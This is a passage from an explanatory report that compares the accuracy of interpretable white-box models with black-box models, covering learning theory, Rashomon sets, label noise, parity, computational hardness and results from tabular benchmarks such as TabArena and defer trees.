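| Little data | 12% + 2% = 14% | 10% + 6% = 16% |
| Much data | 12% + 0.5% = 12.5% | 10% + 1% = 11% |

The white-box class has two points more approximation error than the black box, so it is more accurate only when the black box's estimation error exceeds its own by more than two points. The difference in estimation error is four points with little data and half a point with much data. Two researchers comparing the same two methods on the same problem could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about the accuracy gap in their own samples, if one had little data and the other had much.

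The usual measure of a model class's freedom is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. With m training cases, the estimation error is at most roughly √(VC dimension / m), ignoring constants, so halving this bound takes four times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular model can do much better. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well despite having more weights than training cases. The theory therefore explains why either the simpler or the more complex model can be more accurate, but nobody can calculate the difference for a real network from its size.

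Sometimes the larger class also learns faster. If it contains a model with almost no error, its bound can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Suppose the black-box class has a capacity of 10,000 and contains an almost perfect model. The white-box class has a capacity of 100, but its best model makes many mistakes. With 100,000 cases, the bounds are 10% for the black box and 3.2% for the white box. With a million cases both are 1%, and with four million they are 0.25% and 0.5%. The black-box class then has both the more accurate best model and the smaller bound, despite having a hundred times the capacity.

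A learner can also fail to find the model in its class that best fits the training data. Dziugaite and colleagues call the resulting shortfall optimisation error. CART makes this error on XOR, where a perfect four-leaf tree exists but CART doesn't find it. In these terms, Rudin's complaint is that Breiman mistook CART's optimisation error for the approximation error of all trees.

This argument assumes that the larger class contains the smaller one, which is not always true of networks and trees. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, while a standard network with one hidden layer produces a continuous score. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, proves that no such network can reproduce the jump exactly if its weights must stay within a fixed limit, however many units it has. Blurring the tree's edges with a Gaussian filter makes an exact match possible,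 but the bound on the weights then grows exponentially with the number of features. The network therefore has an approximation error when the score itself is needed. If only the decision matters, the network can produce a smoother score and apply a cutoff that recovers the tree's box-shaped region exactly.

Which models count as readable is also a choice. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, therefore treat the price as a curve that gives the best performance at each level of complexity. In one of their examples, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither feature and 0.25 with both. From their figures, the best model that uses height alone has an error of about 0.42, so most of the benefit comes from one feature. The two-feature model is also harder to interpret, because it subtracts points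 for weight although heavier children tend to be older. The subtraction makes sense only as a correction to the points for height. Counting coefficients misses this difficulty, so Bertsimas and colleagues propose measures that also include the model's accuracy at each stage as a reader builds it up.

### Many good models, some of them simple

Choosing a readable model loses no accuracy if one of the most accurate models is readable. This is more likely when there are many accurate models, which Breiman noticed is often the case. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 features had performed equally well on test data. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights had done slightly worse than his scorecard.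 Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy problems.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea exact. For a class of models F, a measure of training error L and a margin θ, they define

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

where f\* is the model in F with the lowest training error. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class, size is just the number of models.

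They first assume that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models for the same chance. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. Small trees, for example, could all lie in a part of the class that contains no good models.

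A second theorem uses a geometric condition instead of the lottery. Suppose every good complex model has a simple neighbour that makes almost the same predictions. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains some model together with everything close to it. Then that model's simple neighbour is in the set too. If the set contains four such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

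The theorem assumes that the Rashomon set is large, that the simple class has a member near every good complex model, and that the loss is smooth, meaning that a slight change in a model changes its loss only slightly. Mathematicians have proved the second assumption for some pairs of classes. For example, step functions can approximate smooth curves, although this may take many steps. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are hard to check for most methods and datasets.

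They suggest running several different standard algorithms as an indirect test. If all of them perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for. They also studied what happens as a model class grows, using deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials on 52 public datasets. On all 52, the error first fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. The bend in this curve was often a good place to stop adding complexity. The result doesn't rule out an accuracy gap, because it compares simple and complex models within one family rather than across families, such as trees and neural networks.

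### Why noise might produce good simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcome that the features can't predict. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he later finds a job, which isn't in any court record. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

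Semenova and colleagues argue in four steps. First, noise makes a model's results more variable. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of its loss, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Second, this makes performance on a sample a poorer guide to performance on new cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured error rate rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Third, an analyst who tests models on held-out data sees that the complex ones overfit and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues flipped more and more labels in four datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell. Fourth, a larger share of the models in a simpler class are good. On 19 datasets, this share fell as trees grew from one level to seven or as linear models grew from one feature to four.

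More directly, flipping labels at random also narrows the differences between models' error rates. A second model that is wrong in 15% of cases before the flips is wrong in 29% after them, so its disadvantage against the first model shrinks from five percentage points to three. Flipping a share ρ of all labels at random multiplies every such difference by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees with up to four levels rose on average. The COMPAS data and a set of FICO credit records, which are noisy to begin with, had more good trees than cleaner datasets.

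Rudin adds that there must be "sufficient noise" and that the simple class must represent the functions in the complex class well enough, but she doesn't say how much noise is sufficient. The 2023 paper goes further and tells analysts who suspect any noise at all to expect good performance from simpler models. This is too strong. If 1% of the labels are flipped at random, a black box that was two percentage points more accurate than the simple model is still 1.96 points more accurate.

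How much noise it takes to justify a simpler model depends on the number of cases, because noise increases the estimation error and more data reduces it. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a user has to simplify the class whenever there is label noise, even if a complex process generated the data. That is good advice for a few thousand court records, but with many millions of cases, the analyst in the third step may see no overfitting and have no reason to simplify. In the table of invented figures, the black box wins when there is a lot of data, even if its entire 10% approximation error consists of noise.

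The theorem about simple neighbours also needs a smooth loss, but the noise experiments count mistakes, and a tiny change in a score can turn a correct decision into a mistake. Semenova and colleagues say that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than tight mathematical bounds do. The argument gives a good reason to look for an accurate simple model when outcomes are noisy and data are limited, but it can't guarantee that one exists.

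### Noisy tables and nearly noise-free images

Rudin uses noise to explain why neural networks dominate some fields and not others. Image recognition, including Breiman's handwritten digits, has almost no noise, and she puts language in the same group. Reoffending, loan default and manhole fires are noisy. In her view, neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and can't, because most methods already come close to the best possible accuracy.

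The two groups differ in more than noise, because pixels lack the meaning that columns in a credit file have. A short rule about individual pixels would recognise chairs badly even if the labels were very noisy, because the same chair can appear anywhere in the picture. Some noise-free problems are also simple. For example, a tree with four leaves may exactly state a tax allowance that depends only on income and number of children. Language fits the scheme less well than vision, since people often disagree about whether a film review is positive. The meaning of the features probably explains at least as much of the contrast as noise does.

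Noise also depends on what the lender or the court records. Default may look largely random to a lender who knows five facts from an application form, but it looks less random to one who also sees daily account balances. As richer data make the outcome more predictable, the noise argument weakens, and a black box may have more patterns to exploit. Researchers have also measured which properties of a dataset go with a large accuracy gap between simple and black-box models.

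### What shallow trees can approximate

The noise argument relies on a simple class that can imitate a complex one. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when trees can do this. They take a fixed target without noise, such as the decisions of a neural network, and a set of simple conditions from which to build trees. They then ask how deep a tree must be to agree with the target on all but a share ε of cases, for every possible distribution of cases. If the conditions have a finite VC dimension, exactly one of three things is true:

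- For some distributions, no tree gets below a certain error, however deep it is.
- Trees can get as close to the target as anyone likes, but no formula gives a depth that is enough for a chosen ε under every distribution.
- One fixed depth is enough for every ε and every distribution.

One example is a ball, or a disc in two dimensions, with points inside it in one class and points outside in the other. A decision tree that can only make vertical cuts can't separate the centre from a point far above it, because the two have the same horizontal position. A tree that can cut along any straight line can approximate the disc as closely as required, but the number of cuts it needs grows without limit as the cases crowd closer to the edge.

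If the disc is surrounded by a strip with no cases in it, however, a polygon can run through the strip and classify every case correctly. If the strip is a tenth as wide as the disc's radius, an octagon is enough, so the tree has to check at most eight conditions. If it is a hundredth as wide, the polygon needs 23 sides. An ordinary decision tree, which compares one feature at a time with a threshold, has to build the edge out of steps. A fixed number of steps is enough if there is an empty strip, but without one the tree needs ever more.

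Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no intermediate cases, in which the necessary depth grows slowly as ε shrinks. Suppose trees of some fixed depth d can always beat a coin toss by a fixed amount, whatever the distribution. Then, for any finite set of cases, a theorem from game theory guarantees a mixture of such trees whose majority vote is right on every case, and a limited number of trees drawn from the mixture are enough to preserve this. The proof combines them into one tree by placing a copy of the second tree at every leaf of the first, a copy of the third at every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf takes the majority vote of the trees along its path. The combined tree has a fixed depth that doesn't depend on the set, so a sampling argument extends the result to any distribution. If no such d exists, they construct a distribution for which any proposed formula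 for the depth fails.

A fixed depth can still be large. Combining 15 trees with three levels each gives a tree with 45 levels and up to 35 trillion leaves. If the data consist of k yes-or-no features, every target belongs to the third group, because a tree can check all k features. The result identifies targets that a given set of conditions can never capture, but it gives little assurance that a model will be small enough to read easily. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how much data and computing it takes to find the trees.

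### Parity, where a tree must be huge

Parity, meaning whether the number of true conditions is odd or even, is the standard example of a target that requires too large a tree. An exact tree for k conditions needs 2ᵏ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 conditions. If all combinations are equally common, a leaf that leaves any condition unchecked is right only half the time, so a tree with 1,000 leaves for 20 conditions has an error of at least 49.95%.

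A neural network can compute the same pattern with 20 hidden units. The first unit switches on if at least one condition holds, the second if at least two hold, and so on up to 20. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third and continues to alternate. If three conditions hold, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. If four hold, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which means even. The network needs about 440 numbers instead of a million leaves. This comparison doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

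Parity also shows why noise alone doesn't make simple trees accurate. If noise randomly flips 20% of the outcomes, the network's error is 20%, while the error of the tree with 1,000 leaves is still almost 50%. Rudin's second condition fails because small trees can't represent the pattern.

The example counts against trees more than against readable models in general. "Approve if an odd number of these conditions hold" is a readable sentence, and a symbolic regression program that may divide by two and take the remainder could express it in one line. A small network can also represent the rule, but training may not find it. Knowing any 19 of the 20 conditions doesn't help predict the answer, so a learner that improves in small steps gets no early sign of progress. Parity is also unlike most decisions about loans or patients, where one more bad sign rarely reverses the meaning of all the others.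 The example proves that the accuracy gap for a given kind of white-box model can be enormous, but not how often that happens.

### Why the shortest formula can be the hardest to find

Even if an accurate and readable model exists, finding it may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a kind of rule that has three alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by AND. A lender might approve anyone who satisfies at least one of these:

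- steady job AND no missed payment
- low balance AND owns a home
- has a guarantor AND small loan

The same policy can also be written as a list of requirements, all of which an applicant must meet. The first is "steady job OR low balance OR guarantor", the second is "steady job OR low balance OR small loan", and so on through all eight ways of taking one condition from each alternative. With five conditions in each alternative, there would be 125 requirements.

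The longer form is easier to learn. If some rule with three alternatives fits all the training cases, the learner can list every possible requirement made of three conditions and cross out each one that some approved applicant fails to meet. The remaining requirements will then classify all the training cases correctly. With n features and their negations, there are (2n)³ requirements to check, or 216,000 for 30 features, which a computer can do easily. But the method removes only requirements that the data contradict, so the final list may contain thousands of them, too many to be readable.

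No known algorithm finds the short form efficiently in every case. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always learn a rule with three alternatives and write it in that form. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and RP contains those that an algorithm using random choices can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

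The easy method needs more data, because the number of cases needed to learn the long form grows roughly with n³, while the number needed for the short form grows in proportion to n. Somebody with few cases and plenty of computing time may therefore do better to search for the short rule. This fits the earlier picture, since the short rules form a smaller class with less estimation error. In this example, the readable form takes more computing time to learn but doesn't sacrifice accuracy, because the two forms can express the same policy.

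Finding the best sparse tree, rule list or points-based score can be NP-hard, according to the 2019 paper on Rashomon sets. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems only if P ≠ NP, where P is the set of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 major open problems, but *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

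The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it later that month, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then refuted it too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), times a polynomial. This grows more slowly than any exponential of the form 2ᶜⁿ but faster than any polynomial, so both P ≠ NP and RP ≠ NP could still be true. Claims that relied on the hypothesis to show that finding some readable model must take exponential time have lost their support.

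The refutation won't speed up the search for a readable model in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

All these hardness results concern the worst case, and a lender's records may be much easier. Programs such as GOSDT can often avoid most of the search, and Rudin reports that researchers now find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. Other programs list every good sparse tree for a dataset, so an expert can choose among them. If a search has to stop early, any remaining shortfall on the training data is optimisation error, which more computing time can reduce. Reducing approximation error requires allowing another kind of model.

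## Benchmarks on tabular data

Theory can't predict the accuracy gap for a particular dataset, so researchers measure it by training white-box and black-box models on the same public data and testing them on held-out cases. Rudin expects the gap to be small on tabular data, both in *Interpretable Machine Learning* and elsewhere. The statistician David Hand showed much earlier that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI datasets, an old and heavily used public collection (recounted in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, 2020).

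When a simple model achieves 90% of the best complex model's improvement over always guessing the more common outcome, the remaining gap can seem small or large depending on how it is measured. Suppose that guessing is wrong 40% of the time and the complex model is wrong 10% of the time. The simple model is then wrong 13% of the time, which is three percentage points worse than the complex model but amounts to 30% more mistakes.

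### Models with at most seven parts

In 2022, researchers published a comparison of white-box and black-box models on all 90 yes-or-no problems in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB), a public collection of real and simulated datasets. The white-box models were decision trees with at most seven leaves, logistic regressions with at most seven coefficients, and sets of at most seven rules learned one at a time by a program called RIPPER. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which separate two classes with a curved boundary. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of each dataset and compared the best black box with the best white-box model on the rest, mainly by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

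The black box performed better on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the small models did much better. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a lender would lose by using a readable model on its own records.

The researchers picked each side's best model by its test score, which inflates both sides' results, probably more for the side with more entries. Suppose every model is right in 80% of new cases and is tested on 100 cases, so that each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the scores were independent, the best of three would average 83.4% and the best of six 85.1%, so the side with six entries would seem to lead by 1.7 points without being any better. The black-box side could have up to six entries here, because trees, regressions and rule sets with more than 50 elements also counted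 as black boxes. The actual bias is smaller than in this example, since models tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes.

The cap of seven probably matters more. The rule "at least three of six warning signs" needs a tree with 35 leaves, which exceeds the cap, but a logistic regression can express it with only six coefficients. None of the three kinds of small model can represent parity over five conditions, so a simulated dataset of that type would show a huge gap. A tree with 20 leaves seems to have counted as neither white nor black, although many people could follow it. The cap would also exclude an EBM with 30 features, because it has at least 30 curves. The researchers tested no EBMs of any size.

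They also looked for dataset properties that go with a large gap. The gap was larger where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. Noise lowered the scores of both kinds of model but hurt the black boxes more, as the noise argument predicts. These links are tentative because the researchers tested many properties on only 90 datasets, so some could be significant by chance. Their closing advice to try a black box when noise is high and the data need complex modelling contradicts their finding that noise hurts black boxes more.

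### Training a small model on a black box's predictions

A surrogate model can replace a black box as well as explain it. For each dataset, the same study took the black box that did best in cross-validation and used its predictions in place of the real outcomes in the training data. It then trained a model with at most seven parts on these labels.

A small model could learn more from a black box's predictions than from the recorded outcomes. Suppose ten past applicants have similar records and people like them default 30% of the time, but by bad luck six of these ten defaulted. A small decision tree trained on the outcomes might make a leaf for them and predict default. A black box that draws on thousands of other applicants may predict repayment for all ten, so a tree trained on its predictions would not be fitted to the misleading outcomes.

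The surrogates scored slightly higher on average than small models trained on the real outcomes (p = 0.003). The improvement came from the datasets where black boxes had the advantage, and there was no significant difference on the others. The surrogates still usually scored lower than the black boxes.

The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers could choose each surrogate from five methods but each ordinary white-box model from only three. One of the two extra methods, RuleFit, adds up weighted rules taken from a collection of trees. A single rule can contain several conditions, so seven RuleFit terms can hold more information than seven coefficients. Some of the improvement may come from the extra methods rather than the black box's labels.

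Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply to this use, because the surrogate itself makes the decision and a reader can follow the actual calculation.

A surrogate can copy a black box exactly if its size is unlimited. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same decisions as a given forest. The paper notes that methods that guarantee the forest's performance often need many more leaves than a reader would want.

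### What additive models change

Other comparisons allow larger white-box models, such as the sparsity-ranked lasso, which its developers tested in 2024 on 110 PMLB datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 rows and at most 50 features. The lasso is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The sparsity-ranked version also considers the square of each feature and the product of every pair. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so an ordinary lasso would select many of them by chance. The sparsity-ranked version therefore penalises squares and products more heavily than single features. Its developers concluded that it usually predicted about as well as random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and boosted trees, and sometimes better.

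The developers compared their method with fairly weak competitors, mostly using default settings from popular software packages, and they acknowledge that newer methods would probably do better. For yes-or-no outcomes, they tuned their own method to estimate probabilities well but tuned the black boxes to classify the most cases correctly. They judged all the models by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Good probability estimates help with ranking, so the difference in tuning probably favoured their method. Leaving out large datasets may have favoured it too, because complex models need many cases to outperform simpler ones.

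Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tuned their models much more thoroughly. They compared seven GAMs with seven widely used machine-learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This is a modest claim, because GAMs only have to match the best black box sometimes to disprove a strict trade-off. A hospital or lender also needs to know how often GAMs fall short and by how much.

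Zhao and Welsch, who developed FlagGAM, published scores that show this for six well-known datasets. The scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Zhao and Welsch repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data and ran the EBM without pair tables. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

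| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | XGBoost minus EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.011 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.013 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.023 |
| Adult income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 | 0.007 |
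| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.014 |

XGBoost beat the EBM on all six datasets, with the largest gap on German credit. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one good and one bad, XGBoost would rank about 815 pairs correctly and the EBM about 792. There was almost no difference on breast cancer.

The measured performance gap depends heavily on which white-box model is used. Logistic regression trails XGBoost by 0.033 on average, while the EBM trails it by about 0.012, so the gap would be almost three times as large in a study limited to linear models as in one that included EBMs. The choice of black-box model matters just as much. The EBM beat the random forest on four of the six datasets, so if random forests had been the strongest rival, the same experiment would have suggested that white-box models usually win.

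According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), generalised additive models (GAMs), which include EBMs, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

### A comparison without black boxes

The largest study of white-box models includes no black-box models for comparison. Billa and colleagues tested nine methods on 137 PMLB regression datasets and seven on 79 binary classification datasets, with some methods used in both. They removed simulated datasets because many come from exact physical formulas, which would favour symbolic regression. They limited trees to six levels, or up to 64 leaves, so a tree could be nine times as large as in the 90-dataset comparison.

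The methods differed clearly in how well they predicted numerical outcomes. EBMs came first, and symbolic regression came next along with two other flexible methods, IGANN (a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks) and a lasso on powers and products of the features. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and a method that predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases were in the bottom group. The ranking changed little when the test cases had higher or lower outcomes than the training cases.

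For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a small lead and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, did badly. The other methods' scores overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them, and grouping the datasets by size, number of features or overlap between the classes hardly helped. The researchers also trained a model to predict the white-box methods' scores from such properties of a dataset. It explained 64% of the variation in scores when the outcome was an amount, but only 28% when it was yes or no.

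Part of the reason may be that an error in a predicted probability need not change a yes-or-no decision. If a lender approves anyone with a risk below 10%, two models that put an applicant's risk at 2% and 8% lead to the same decision, even though one of them is far off. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking stayed unclear when Billa and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities themselves.

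These results can't show the accuracy gap between white-box and black-box models because they include no black-box models. If a tree, a GAM and a logistic regression all score 80% on the same data, they may all be close to the best possible score, as the idea of large Rashomon sets would suggest. Or they may all miss a pattern that would let a black box reach 95%.

The study shows that researchers predicting house prices will overstate the performance gap between white-box and black-box models if they represent the white-box side with only a linear model or a small tree. In the same study, GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than greedily grown trees but slightly less accurate overall. This is possible because GOSDT guarantees optimality only on the training data.

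### EBMs in the newest rankings

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct flaws in older benchmarks. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51, dropping duplicates, simulated data, images turned into tables, datasets with leaked answers, and those without a real prediction task. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their standards. They also consulted the developers of many of the models, including EBMs, about which settings to try, and tested each model with its default settings and up to 200 random ones.

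They rank models by Elo, the system used for chess players. Each dataset counts as a series of matches, and a model wins a match when it predicts better than its opponent. A model that is d points ahead of another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for each loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000.

With tuning and ensembling (averaging the predictions of several versions of a model), EBMs scored 1,292. The boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM scored 1,446 and 1,532, and the neural network RealMLP scored 1,569. EBMs should therefore beat the default random forest on about 84% of datasets but lose to LightGBM on about 80%. Zhao and Welsch found a similar pattern on six datasets, where EBMs usually beat random forests and always lost to boosted trees.

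Elo ignores the size of each win, so a model that is slightly worse on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is far worse on every dataset. The EBM rating is also for an average of several EBMs, and a single EBM that somebody could read might score lower. If the outcome is an amount, the average is itself an EBM, because the reader can average the curves, but if the outcome is yes or no, an average of the predicted probabilities no longer splits exactly into one curve per feature.

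Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known, have since taken the top places from boosted trees. These are large neural networks that are trained once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and then applied to new tables without further training. To make an artificial table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of others, and picks some variables as features and one as the outcome. During training, the model is given some rows with their outcomes and learns to predict the outcomes of the rest. A lender would give the trained model the records of past borrowers together with a new application, and the model would return a prediction directly.

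These models are black boxes in the sense that they are too complex for a person to follow. They make a prediction for one applicant through many layers of calculation that compare her with all the past borrowers in the table, and they produce no separate set of rules or curves for the lender's data.

In 2025, TabPFN could handle only the 33 TabArena datasets with at most 10,000 training rows, but it excelled on those. Its developers' later paper, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks a newer version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, first on TabArena overall and on the 15 largest datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 training rows.

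*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) includes a TabArena table with 99 entries. The table has some credibility because the paper's own foundation model ranks only eleventh. Another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, leads with 1,957 points, compared with 1,411 for the tuned and ensembled LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. LightGBM has fewer points than in 2025 because many strong opponents have joined, so the 2025 rating for EBMs can't be compared directly with these ratings.

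The table also includes improvability, the percentage by which the best method on each dataset lowers a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. It is 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as 1 − AUROC, so if LightGBM has an AUROC of 0.90, a 17% lower error means an AUROC of about 0.917. This difference is roughly as large as the gap between the EBM and XGBoost on the six datasets above, and adds to that gap. The 17% is slightly too high, because luck accounts for some of the lead that the best of 99 entries has on each test set.

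The same report covers BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, some of which test models on later periods or on new groups of cases. Its only white-box entries are linear models, and their results again depend on the type of outcome. Based on the ratings, a tuned and ensembled linear model should beat LightGBM on about 25% of the classification datasets but only about 10% of the regression datasets. On classification it also rates slightly above a tuned random forest, although its average error is larger. It seems to predict very well on some datasets and badly on others, as in the 2022 comparison. Because BeyondArena doesn't include EBMs, which Billa and colleagues found far more accurate than linear models on regression, it may exaggerate the accuracy gap between white-box and black-box models on those datasets.

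The older conclusions only partly hold. Black boxes still perform better on most datasets, and readable models still come close on many of them. But in the studies that found little or no gap, the strongest black boxes were random forests, small neural networks or boosted trees, and foundation models now outperform all of these. The gap between EBMs and the best black box has therefore grown, even though EBMs perform as well as before.

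A few researchers are trying to make foundation models readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last part of such a model with a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, where a case's weight depends on how similar it is to the new one. If a prediction rests on three past borrowers with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk is 50%. On 55 datasets, models altered to predict this way did about as well as existing foundation models.

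An applicant could look up the borrowers who determined her result, but she could not learn why the model matched them to her. A neural network computes the similarity, and it may have used income, age or some mixture of all the features. The prediction can be traced to past cases but not to named features, so this is not a white-box model in the sense used here. Miftachov and colleagues also describe GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM in one step. Its output would be a white-box model, even though a black box generated the curves.

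### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

Heile and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that black boxes remain more accurate on some datasets, mainly less noisy ones. They built multistage defer trees to limit black-box use to the cases that need it.

A defer tree is a decision tree in which a leaf can either make a prediction or pass the case on. The algorithm looks for a tree with a low value of

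errors + η × deferred cases + τ × splits

where the user sets the price of a deferral, η, and the price of a split, τ. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf. The leaf's best prediction would be wrong for 30 of them and the black box would be wrong for 10. With η = 0.1, deferring costs 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30, so the leaf passes its cases on. With η = 0.25, deferring costs 35 and the leaf makes the prediction itself.

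The deferred cases go to a second tree, which can also predict or defer. After a few stages, the remaining cases go to the black box. At each stage the algorithm trains a new black box and a new tree, mainly on the deferred cases. It gives the other cases less weight the further they are from the deferred ones. If it ignored them, the black box would have little training data and could overfit on the cases the trees defer to it. In an example with bicycle rental data, the readable part consists of two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree defer to the second, and three leaves of the second defer to XGBoost.

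Heile and colleagues compared the method with a carefully trained single tree and with XGBoost. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each predicted correctly on six of their 17 main datasets. The defer trees could pass at most 25% of cases to XGBoost.

| Dataset | Single tree | Defer trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Adult income | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
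| California housing | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Phishing websites | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

The single tree's results update the 2022 comparison with better trees and a stronger black box. The gap between the tree and the black box is still small on most datasets and large on a few. Across all 17 datasets, the median gap between the single tree and XGBoost is 1.5 percentage points. The gap is below one point on six datasets, including one where the tree is slightly ahead, and above two points on another six, with a maximum of 6.6 on Rl.

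Some of the small accuracy gaps look larger when measured in mistakes. On phishing websites, the tree is only two points behind XGBoost, but it makes about 77% more mistakes (an error rate of 4.7% against 2.7%). On home equity credit it makes only 2% more, since XGBoost is wrong in almost 29% of cases. A bank that uses a tree for this credit decision loses very little accuracy, while an email provider that uses one to block phishing sites would let many more through or block many more legitimate sites.

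The defer trees recover most of the difference. They come within one percentage point of XGBoost on all 17 datasets except Rl. Heile and colleagues also found that the method must defer about 40% of cases to get within two points on all 25 datasets in their full collection. The other methods that combine readable models with a black box had to defer most cases to achieve this.

XGBoost is no longer the strongest competitor, so a method that only matches it still performs worse than foundation models. However, the method works with any black box, so a foundation model could replace XGBoost. The final model can also be an EBM or another tree, which would make the whole system readable but might lower its accuracy.

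A lender that used defer trees could show every applicant which conditions led to a prediction or a deferral. It could fully explain most decisions, but not those deferred to the black box. Those cases are hard to predict correctly with a small tree, and the applicants involved may well have the most reason to dispute the result.

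## Single-domain comparisons in justice, credit and medicine

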